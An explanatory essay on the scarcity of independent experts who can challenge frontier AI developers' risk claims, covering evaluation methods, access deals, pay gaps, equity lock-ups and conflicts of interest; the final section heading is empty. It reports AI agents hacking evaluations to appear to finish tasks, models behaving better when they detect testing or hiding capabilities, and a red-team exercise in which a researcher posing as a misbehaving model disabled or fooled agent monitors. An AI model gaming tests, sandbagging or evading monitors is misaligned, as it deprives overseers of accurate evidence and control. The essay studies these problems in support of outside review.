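# Why independent experts who can challenge frontier AI developers are scarce, and what conflicts they carry

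## What an opposing expert must be able to do

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish safety policies that name capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. One example is a model that can give substantial help towards a biological weapon. The company also judges whether its own model has reached a threshold. A counter-expert is someone outside the company who is competent to dispute that judgement, and an adversarial reviewer is a counter-expert formally assigned to find flaws in the company's evidence. Few people can do this work, and many of them have ties to the companies whose claims they would be testing.

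### How a developer places a model below a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, describes a two-stage process, with both stages run by internal teams. First the team tests whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, the company adds safeguards, and the team judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A finding of "below the threshold" therefore ends the process for that danger after the first stage.

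Thresholds usually come in grades. OpenAI calls its grades High and Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its November models, assigns particular tests to particular grades. Two models launched on the same day can receive different grades. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

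The tests vary in cost and realism. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote before February 2025, describes the main kinds. The cheapest are automated question sets, in which a language model grades the answers against an expert-written rubric. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a multi-step task, such as finding a hidden "flag" on a target computer. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The institute estimated that a round of automated tests takes a few days and full expert testing takes several weeks, and it warned against making strong claims from automated tests alone.

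A score from any of these depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the full extent of an ability in a test. A model may fail a task that it would pass with a better prompt, extra training, tools, or its refusals removed. The institute tried all of these and still thought it was a long way from being able to claim it had found the most that a well-motivated attacker might achieve. A low score could therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. The model may also have held back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists among its limitations that those capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

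A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic's report starts each argument with a threat model, an account of how the harm would come about. For misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions), the report then makes eight numbered claims, two of them split into sub-claims, with verdicts like "unlikely", "low" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These claims are connected judgements, and a reviewer can challenge any of them.

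A company that places a model below the threshold is claiming that it can confidently rule out the danger, and it ultimately has to show that the evidence supports this. In 2025, for example, Anthropic tightened safeguards on Claude Opus 4 even though it had not established that the model could help people with basic scientific training make weapons. It did so because the model's test results had improved to the point where Anthropic "could no longer confidently rule out" such help.

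People who look at the same evidence can disagree about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's August report also reworded two thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worried that the new weapons wording covers only models that substitute for scarce human experts, and predicted that a developer whose model crossed a threshold without causing harm would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it.

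### Why public material rarely settles the matter

An outsider who doubts such a decision would want to rerun the tests. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that this is often hard. The reviewer may need a near-identical version of the model and the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rubrics. Some techniques expose company secrets, and the models' outputs vary from run to run anyway.

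Some tests work only because they are private. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights an exploratory OpenAI test of whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI built it on 21 results that seven academics had not yet published. The design is sensible because a model cannot have memorised an unpublished result, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

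Developers also withhold evidence from the public reports, and they have good reasons for withholding some of it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety evidence could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training. But these omissions seriously limit public argument. For one earlier review, METR had five passages that were missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In a METR pilot review in 2025, the private evidence also included interviews with key employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

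Some of the relevant facts are about the company's conduct, and testing a public model would not reveal them. For example, outsiders learned from Anthropic's own August report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for a set of contractor conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web put the number of conversations at 133 million in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

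Full disclosure would not fix everything, though. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that there is much to verify yet. She writes that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks. Anthropic, itself a developer, comes close to conceding this in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), where it says that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it and that good tests are hard to build.

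In rare cases, evidence from outside a company does help experts assess its risk claims. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion of very low risk. METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because there were no public reports of the model automating a key field of research. But METR's staff knew how to weigh that evidence, and they had also seen non-public material.

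### Four requirements

An adversarial reviewer needs competence, access, independence, and the willingness to publish an unwelcome conclusion. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, sets out much the same requirements, divided differently, in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed.

An opposing expert has to know two subjects. A reviewer of a claim about biological weapons, for example, has to understand both the biology and the many ways a test of a language model can mislead. METR's review of Anthropic's February report shows roughly the level of skill required. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI could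 speed up research substantially before automating it fully, a route to harm that Anthropic had missed in its overall argument.

The best recent example of why access matters comes from biosecurity. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes work on several variants of OpenAI's model, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio had under three weeks, from 26 October to 13 November. It found that an early variant, with the external filters switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused all along, so a tester with access only to those would have missed the problem.

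The remaining two requirements are easiest to see when all the others are met. Suppose a developer says its new model cannot help a person with basic scientific training through the hard steps of making a biological weapon, and cites a low score on a troubleshooting test, but the claim is false. The model has the knowledge, but it scored low because it refused many of the questions and the scoring software marked each refusal as wrong.

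If a model scores below a capability threshold because it refused questions it could have answered, a reviewer without competence will assume it doesn't know the answers and approve the result. A competent reviewer without access may suspect the refusals but can query only the public model, which also refuses, so the reviewer can't tell whether it is unwilling or unable to answer. With the transcripts and a version of the model without safeguards, the same reviewer can see the refusals but must still judge whether there are enough of them to overturn the result, and a reviewer who owns many of the developer's shares decides in the company's favour. A reviewer who has no shares but fears losing access to next year's models reaches the right conclusion, tells the company privately, and publishes only mild remarks about methodology, so the model stays below the threshold, as it does in the other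 three cases.

Independence and willingness to publish don't always go together. An employee with a fortune in shares may still speak out, while a professor with no ties may keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit. This is presumably why the AI Evaluator Forum sets separate conditions for them. It wants evaluators to be free of company ownership and of payment that depends on their findings. It also wants them to have protection against retaliatory litigation, and funding they can expect to keep after an unflattering report.

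### Kinds of conflict, and whether they bias anyone

A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias a reviewer's judgement, or that a reasonable outsider would expect to bias it. Five kinds are worth separating because their remedies differ.

A financial conflict exists when the reviewer stands to gain or lose money with the developer, most obviously through shares. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. An employment conflict comes from a past job at the developer or the hope of a future one. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, gives the example of Guidelight, an AI standards group whose chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. (Such a past is also one of the few ways to acquire the competence.)

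Personal conflicts arise from friendship, romance or a shared home. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from the review under the rules for financial auditors.

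An organisational conflict belongs to the institution, but it can affect a reviewer who has no personal ties to the developer. The reviewer's employer may sell other services to the developer, depend on the developer for access, or share board members with a supposedly separate evaluator. Bak-Coleman reports that some names recur across the evaluation groups, so agreement among those groups may not amount to several independent opinions.

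A reviewer has an ideological conflict when one answer would support a view of AI they are already committed to. This kind of conflict is the hardest to identify. Critics often point to effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good per unit of money or effort, whose donors fund much AI safety work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to the movement. A reviewer who expects catastrophe may find danger too readily, and one who wants AI built quickly may dismiss it. Disqualifying everyone with a firm opinion would exclude nearly everyone who has thought about the subject.

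None of these ties proves bias. Actual bias means that the reviewer would have reached a different conclusion without the tie, and a single review almost never shows this because nobody sees what the reviewer would otherwise have written. Perceived bias requires only that an outsider have reasonable grounds for suspicion. When METR reviewed the February report, for example, staff with social ties to AI companies publicly told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate, which counts against actual bias in that instance. But they also endorsed the company's overall conclusion, and a sceptic who knows about the ties can discount that endorsement.

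Perceived bias is more than a public relations problem when the evidence is redacted. If readers could inspect the data, they could ignore the reviewer's friendships and check the reasoning. Without the data they have to rely on the reviewer's standing, so a suspected tie takes away much of the review's value even if the reviewer was scrupulous. The AI Security Institute hoped that third-party evaluation would eliminate "real or perceived conflicts", but whether it does depends on who the third parties are.

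### Why the question became practical in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter links to statements on the idea by Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists independent audits among its main points. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, on terms that Anthropic can revoke. It had already engaged the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)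 says that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation capacity over five years, but that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. By early December the accord's signatories had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). That gave the six companies a few weeks to find auditors, though the Frontier Model Forum itself says that few organisations are qualified to do the work.

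## How the knowledge and the people came to sit inside a few companies

Challenging a frontier AI developer requires knowledge that comes mostly from working with frontier models before their release, and only a handful of companies have such models. Those companies also pay far more than evaluation organizations can. Competent outsiders are therefore scarce, though less so in biology and cybersecurity. People disagree about how much of the shortage developers cause by limiting access.

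### What a reviewer learns on the job

METR's August 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, describes an evaluator's daily work. The evaluator connects a model to a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in many steps. They then run the model on the tasks, read the transcripts closely enough to spot bugs, and decide which results matter for risk.

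Experience helps at every stage, because the errors are easy to miss. A faulty scaffold can make a strong model look weak. A model can also look strong by cheating, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes AI agents that appeared to complete long tasks but had hacked the evaluation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February warns that AI systems typically detect when someone is testing them and can behave better as a result. To address this, METR was considering very realistic simulations, though it did not know whether they would be feasible. It was also considering probes that look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal computations, which an outsider who can only send questions to a public model cannot use.

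A reviewer also has to understand how companies build and train their models. In spring 2026 METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and asked whether the companies would notice if their AI agents misbehaved. Much of the answer depended on monitoring systems that read the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. METR concluded that this monitoring was likely to work, and two of its reasons relied on information from inside the companies. The models' architecture prevented them from carrying out long chains of serial reasoning without writing the steps down. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Someone who has never seen a training pipeline would probably not think to ask about either point.

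This knowledge also goes out of date quickly. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, estimates how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete. Most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, and by early 2026 even an expanded set was nearly too easy. METR had also been running a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, but this method failed because some developers now refused to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. A reviewer who learned these methods in 2024 and then lost touch with the newest models would be relying on tests that no longer work well.

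People can still learn to do this work without having been employed by a developer. METR requires strong software engineering, speed and attention to detail, and treats research taste as nice to have. In a 2024 job advertisement, it counted experience at a frontier lab as a bonus. Its hires in spring 2026 included people straight out of top PhD programmes and some of its own infrastructure contractors. But METR can teach recruits the work largely because four developers let it use their internal models, and few other outside organisations can offer recruits similar access.

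### New researchers and the compute gap

The share of new AI PhDs joining companies has fallen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a survey of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. Of those who went into industry, academia or government in 2024, 65% chose industry, down from 77% in 2022. (The 2024 share is about 63% if graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation are included.) These percentages are based on small numbers. Industry hired 280 of the new PhDs in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while academia went from 79 to 145.

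Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. The argument is sound for new graduates, at least up to 2024, but the survey does not cover professors and mid-career researchers who leave, and its data end before the pay offers of 2025 and 2026. The government figure is more worrying for anyone who hopes that public institutes will check the developers. About 2% of the 2024 graduates took government jobs, which works out at nine people across all public agencies in two countries. Agencies can also hire experienced people and people without doctorates, but a body like the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the American government, cannot count on a large supply of new specialists.

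Researchers who stay at a university cannot build the frontier models they want to study. UNU, the United Nations University, notes in a summary of the same index that industry produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. That share indirectly reflects the gap between industry and universities in compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. Academics can study in detail a small model or one whose developer has published it, but they rarely see how a frontier training run goes wrong or how an ability appears halfway through one.

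In 2017, a student could learn the state of the art from published papers. That year, Google researchers described the Transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT, in an open paper that anyone could build on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have now stopped disclosing training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems, according to UNU. Much of the state of the art now passes between colleagues who have signed confidentiality agreements.

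### Pay and headcount

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has said that METR competes directly with AI developers for staff. Developers' safety arguments depend more and more on details of how they trained a model and built its safeguards, so METR needs people who follow frontier safety research closely, and those people could also work for a developer. Barnes called growing the team the central constraint on METR's research, and said that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree because pay at AI companies was rising so fast.

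METR has responded by raising its own pay. In 2024 it advertised $158,000 to $365,000 for research scientists and $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers. The range in its March listing, *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), was $285,548 to $503,116. The jobs are not identical, but the new range starts about 80% above the old one for scientists and about 60% above the one for engineers.

These are base salaries. METR's *Careers* page calls them "competitive with top AI labs", and its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* says METR might pay exceptional researchers much more than the stated range. Total pay appears less competitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026 and spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of the year. That is nearly $600,000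 per employee over six months, or about $1.2 million a year. This is a rough average cost, not a salary. It covers sales and office staff as well as researchers, and may include share awards and payroll taxes. It is still more than twice the top of METR's base range, and METR has no shares to offer.

Companies pay even more for famous researchers. Google once paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper, and part of the team from his company, Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

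METR is no longer short of money by the standards of a nonprofit. Its *Updates* page lists commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That would pay 25 people at the top of METR's base salary range for more than five years, if METR spent it on nothing else, though Anthropic spends as much on personnel in about four days. Fundraising probably limits METR's hiring less than it did when Barnes described the problem, and the harder task is to find people who will give up a developer's shares.

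The difference in staff size is starker than the difference in pay. In November 2026 METR listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, tests new models from several developers, investigates incidents, and works with the UK's AI Security Institute. It also has a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, on how to assess loss-of-control risks. A regulator that buys advice from METR draws on the same small pool of experts as the companies it regulates.

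Gyges argues that METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Comparing headcounts overstates the problem, because a reviewer doesn't have to repeat the work of 5,300 people, many of whom don't work on safety. A few good reviewers can find a fatal flaw in an argument that hundreds of people helped produce. But they can't watch everything those people do, and embedded evaluators are meant partly to provide continuous observation.

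### Who moves, and where

Most of the prominent moves are from one developer to another, so they don't add to the number of people who can dispute a developer's claims from outside. In June 2026 Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and two days later John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, announced a move from DeepMind to Anthropic. According to an analysis by the data company Zeki Data, reported in Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining talent while DeepMind and, to some extent, Meta were stumbling. Current and former DeepMind staff told Fortune that rivals such as Meta and Microsoft were making aggressive, cash-heavy offers.

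Two researchers went the other way in September 2026, as reported in *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026). Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and that he doubted there would be political will to restrain AI development while outsiders could not see what was happening at the frontier. He wanted to show that independent checks were possible.

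Josh Engels came to METR from Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that he turned down jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI to join. He planned to study how training produces misalignment and whether current safeguards are adequate. Barnes had made a similar move earlier, from alignment work at OpenAI to founding METR.

METR has about 25 technical staff, so two such arrivals are a real gain. They bring recent knowledge of how two developers work, which METR could not easily get by training a new graduate. But both men left because they were alarmed, and an evaluator cannot plan its recruitment around such departures. The offers that Engels refused are a better guide to the market's usual pull. People who do leave may also keep shares in the company they are now supposed to check.

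### Biology and cybersecurity

The shortage is much less severe where the danger falls within an older field. Virologists train in university and government laboratories, and AI companies depend on them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* identifies the three publicly described biology tests that developers use most often. One is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, the nonprofit that tested GPT-6.2 Astra, and another is from the research organisation FutureHouse.

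The virology test asks a model to troubleshoot complicated laboratory protocols, often from text and images together. The questions are meant to have practical relevance and answers that are not on the internet, so many of them depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of only 22.1% on questions within their own sub-areas. That suggests the supply of reviewers is limited even in virology, because a single virologist cannot judge a model's answers across the whole field and a serious review needs several specialists. Those specialists exist, and most of them have never worked for an AI company, but they usually lack the other skill a reviewer needs, which is understanding how a test of a language model can mislead.

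Cybersecurity also has many professionals outside the AI companies, and METR is trying to recruit from among them. In August 2026 it advertised for specialists in cyberforensics, the reconstruction of what happened on a computer system after an intrusion. According to the advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, METR had begun to embed researchers inside developers to investigate incidents and stress-test the systems that monitor AI agents. Someone who has spent years tracing human intruders through a company's logs already has much of the skill needed to trace an AI agent.

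No comparable outside profession exists for claims about misalignment or automated AI research. For example, using a model to speed up a company's own AI research is an activity that hardly exists outside these companies, so few outsiders can judge how large the speedup is. The best-informed people are nearly all current or former employees, or evaluators to whom a developer has given access.

### People or access

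Developers benefit from saying that qualified outsiders are scarce, because it gives them an excuse for the absence of outside review. Barnes objected to this explanation some years before the current deals, in an online discussion of whether Anthropic could find a capable outside auditor. She conceded that METR was short of capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice for all the leading companies, but she thought the companies' unwillingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise. She thought it would be misleading to conclude that Anthropic would love more outside oversight but that nobody could do anything useful.

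A full evaluation of a model takes many people. Barnes thought access was especially likely to be the obstacle for tasks that take far fewer, such as reviewing a safety policy, going through a checklist of good practice, or placing one METR employee inside a company to observe its processes.

Events in 2026 support her on that point. In two exercises, one or two competent people were enough to find weaknesses once the company gave them access. In March a single METR researcher finished three weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher posed as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes, so METR judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same. In October METR described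 a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which two people found a number of new vulnerabilities in three weeks.

Developers have a legitimate reason to be slow in giving outsiders deep access, because each outsider who has it adds another way for secrets to leak. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

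Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in October, goes much further than a three-week visit. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news article, that METR's access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow, pre-agreed categories, such as customer data and model architecture (Сизов, 2026).

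Now that METR's work at Anthropic is no longer limited mainly by access, the main limit may be staffing. If METR sent a team of six to each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, it would need 36 people, more than its entire listed technical staff. METR acknowledged in August that it did not yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed that a formal role in regulation would demand. Its review of Anthropic's models as they stood in mid-July came out sixteen weeks later, on 5 November. Staffing cannot explain the whole delay, because Anthropic did not issue its own report until August, but frontier models change a good deal in sixteen weeks.

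More people would not remove every obstacle, because the science is lacking as well as the staff. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from that assessment, a much broader power than the narrow categories in the October announcement. METR had seen the evidence, but other experts could not check its interpretation, so the access did little to increase the number of people who could join the debate.

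Barnes's old complaint still largely holds elsewhere. Most would-be reviewers have nothing like METR's position at Anthropic, and even an excellent university group can do little without a model to examine. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, which is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, told reporters that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. But access also produces expertise over a few years. One of the two people who tested OpenAI's monitoring in October worked for Redwood Research, a separate organisation, and has now spent three weeks learning things about a frontier developer's internal systems that are not in any public paper.

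## Equity, job offers and personal ties

Frontier developers usually pay their technical staff partly in shares, so many of the people best prepared to check a developer own part of it. Getting rid of the shares can take years. A reviewer who owns none may still hope for a job at the company or have close friends there.

### How an employee comes to own a stake

A developer typically grants a new employee shares, share-like units, or a right to receive or buy shares later, and the employee earns them by staying, a process called vesting. Under a common schedule, a quarter of the grant vests after one year and the rest in instalments over the next three. An employee who leaves after two years keeps half the grant as vested equity and normally loses the other half. Whatever job they take next, the value of that equity still depends on how well the company does.

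While the company is private, its shares trade on no exchange, and it usually restricts private sales. Most employees therefore wait for a tender offer, a sale the company organises at a set price. OpenAI completed one in August 2026. *IPO前再套现*, an article by 李 for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, reports that current and former employees sold about $7 billion of shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Two earlier sales had raised about $1.5 billion and $6.6 billion. OpenAI confidentially filed for a public listing in June but has not announced a date, so its staff still depend on such sales.

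Anthropic also ran share sales for its staff. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out at $14 billion, which probably overlaps with OpenAI's figures. But taking part in a sale doesn't always shrink a person's stake. One Anthropic employee wrote in an online discussion that many colleagues had probably used the proceeds of earlier sales to exercise stock options, buying more of the company's shares at a price fixed in advance.

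The company decides when a tender offer happens and who may take part. This gives it some leverage over former staff even without an explicit threat to cancel their equity, like the one that caused a scandal at OpenAI in 2024.

### What a public listing changes

Anthropic's shares had no public market until they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Under the prospectus the company filed two days earlier, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), existing stockholders were to sell only 23.6 million of the 825 million shares on offer.

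Everyone else was subject to a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for some time after a listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) sets out the terms. Current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could together sell up to 316 million shares from the first trading day, capped at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings. More shares may become available for sale 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus, the last of which falls in early February 2027. If 316 million shares is the full 10%, the group held about 3.2 billion locked-up shares, worth roughly $300 billion at the first day's closing price.

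A listing therefore lets a former employee sell all their shares, but not immediately. It also makes the shares subject to insider trading law, which restricts trading on important information that the public doesn't have. According to *anthropic may mandate employee stock sale plans post ipo*, a web summary of a Reuters report, Anthropic may require all its staff to sell only through trading plans fixed in advance, because even an engineer's knowledge of what a model can do might count as inside information. Under American rules revised in 2022, such a plan includes a waiting period between its adoption and the first trade.

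An outside reviewer who has read a developer's unpublished test results could be in the same position. It is safest to sell before the review starts, because the reviewer may not be free to sell afterwards. In the autumn of 2026 the lock-up made that very difficult. Someone who left Anthropic with a large unsold stake and joined an evaluator in October could not have sold on the exchange before November, and could have sold only a small part then. Anthropic's own condition was that evaluators hold no equity in the company under review. To meet it, a recent leaver would have had to surrender the shares, which is a lot to ask of someone who has just taken a pay cut, or find some other way to dispose of them.

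### What an adverse finding can cost a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer earns $250,000 a year and holds $2 million of shares in the developer under review. If an adverse finding would cut the share price by 5%, publishing it would cost the reviewer $100,000, or 40% of a year's salary. Evidence about a model often has more than one plausible reading, so the reviewer has a financial reason to favor the milder one even if nobody threatens or bribes them.

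A 5% move is ordinary for a newly listed company. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 against an offer price of $83 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). A holding worth $2 million at the opening price lost about $260,000 by the close. If an adverse finding led to a 5% fall, the same holding would lose only $100,000. But a reviewer who held those shares could avoid that loss by softening a paragraph, whereas they can do nothing about ordinary market swings.

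Investors might not punish every adverse finding, though. If a reviewer found that a model's weapons safeguards didn't work, the company might have to delay a launch, and the shares would probably fall. But if the reviewer found that the model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, investors might take it as proof that the company was ahead of its rivals. A reviewer with shares would then profit from overstating the danger. So a reader who knows only that the reviewer owns shares can't assume that the review understates the danger.

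Before a company goes public, its shares have no daily price that a finding could move, so the incentive for an expert who owns them is vaguer. The expert has to guess how the finding might affect the next tender offer or the eventual listing. That delay may weaken the temptation, but it also means the expert can't sell the shares in the meantime.

A job offer can create the same incentive for someone who owns no shares. Suppose the hypothetical reviewer still earns $250,000, but has no shares and is discussing a job with the developer that would pay $375,000. Over four years, the job would bring in an extra $500,000. If the reviewer thinks an adverse finding would lower the chance of getting the job from 60% to 40%, publishing it has an expected cost of 20% of $500,000, or $100,000 again. The real gap in pay is probably larger, given what Anthropic spends per employee.

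Prospective jobs are harder to deal with than shares. A reviewer can declare shares and eventually sell them, but may hope for a job long before there are any talks to declare. That hope may give the reviewer less incentive to go easy on the company than the salary suggests. It may even encourage criticism, because a sensible company would want to hire the person who found a serious flaw in its safety case. The effect depends as much on how the reviewer expects the company to respond to criticism as on the salary.

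### Whether safety staff should take equity at all

The developers' own staff run most of the tests and write the risk reports, and they generally hold shares in their employer. Before Anthropic's listing, employees and critics argued about this at length in online discussions among AI safety researchers.

The critics thought that refusing equity was one of the most basic precautions for anyone in such a role. They argued that an employee whose evaluation might show that further training or release was unsafe should not stand to lose a huge sum by saying so. Because nobody can yet measure AI risk well, they expected that a dangerous decision would seldom be obvious. They worried that even honourable people rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous, though they did not accuse Anthropic's staff of dishonesty. One critic also wanted staff who influence risk assessments to sell their shares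 in other AI companies, but admitted that this is hard when AI makes up so much of the stock market.

One employee who had recently joined Anthropic conceded that equity could bias a safety evaluation, and that it could also lead a person who saw the facts clearly to choose what was best for shareholders over what was best for the world. They thought the problem was worst among the company's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. The employee still planned to accept the equity for the time being, because the money would allow large donations and provide security, help for family and the freedom to fund their own projects later. They said they would try to manage their finances so that they could comfortably leave, or see the shares lose value.

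Another employee doubted that equity affected their decisions much. They had argued internally for things that would cost Anthropic money and could not recall thinking about their shares while doing so. They had also made a binding pledge to give half the shares to charity. They thought the social and professional setting distorts judgement far more, and that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco alone has perhaps ten times the effect of equity.

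The first part of that defence is weak because, as another participant pointed out, people are often unaware of what influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it. The pledge doesn't remove the financial interest either, since a donor wants the donation to be large. The employee replied that colleagues had pledged far more, so anyone who shared their charitable aims would want the company to prosper anyway. The point about social setting is much stronger, but it gives reason to worry about both influences. It also counts against outside evaluators who hold no shares but have many friends at the companies they review.

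If a company simply denied shares to its safety staff, they would earn far less than the colleagues who make models more capable, and some good researchers would switch to that work. The company could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash, at some cost to itself. That wouldn't make them independent, because they could still lose their salaries by annoying their boss.

Participants also disagreed about how equity affects a speaker's credibility. A safety researcher who owns shares may be more persuasive inside the company, because they can tell colleagues that a delay will hurt everyone in the room, including themselves. This works badly in public, where many people already believe that AI companies warn of extinction to make their products sound powerful, and so don't hear such a warning as going against the speaker's own interests.

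Anthropic has accepted the critics' principle for some roles. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the company's directors, is meant to consist of "financially disinterested trustees", according to its prospectus. Anthropic applies a similar standard to outside evaluators. It has also created a class of stock for employees, Class E, that carries votes on certain limited matters but no economic rights, so it is willing to give people a vote without a share of its profits. A commenter in one of the online discussions proposed extending the principle to a member of Anthropic's alignment science team, who would report to the trust, hold no equity and ideally be employed by the trust, so that Anthropic could not dismiss them.

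That proposal seems better than banning shares for everyone. The case for paying cash instead is strongest for the few people who decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because outsiders have to trust their judgement more than anyone else's and replacing their shares would cost a company of Anthropic's size very little. The case is much weaker for an engineer who maintains the testing software.

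### The cases on record

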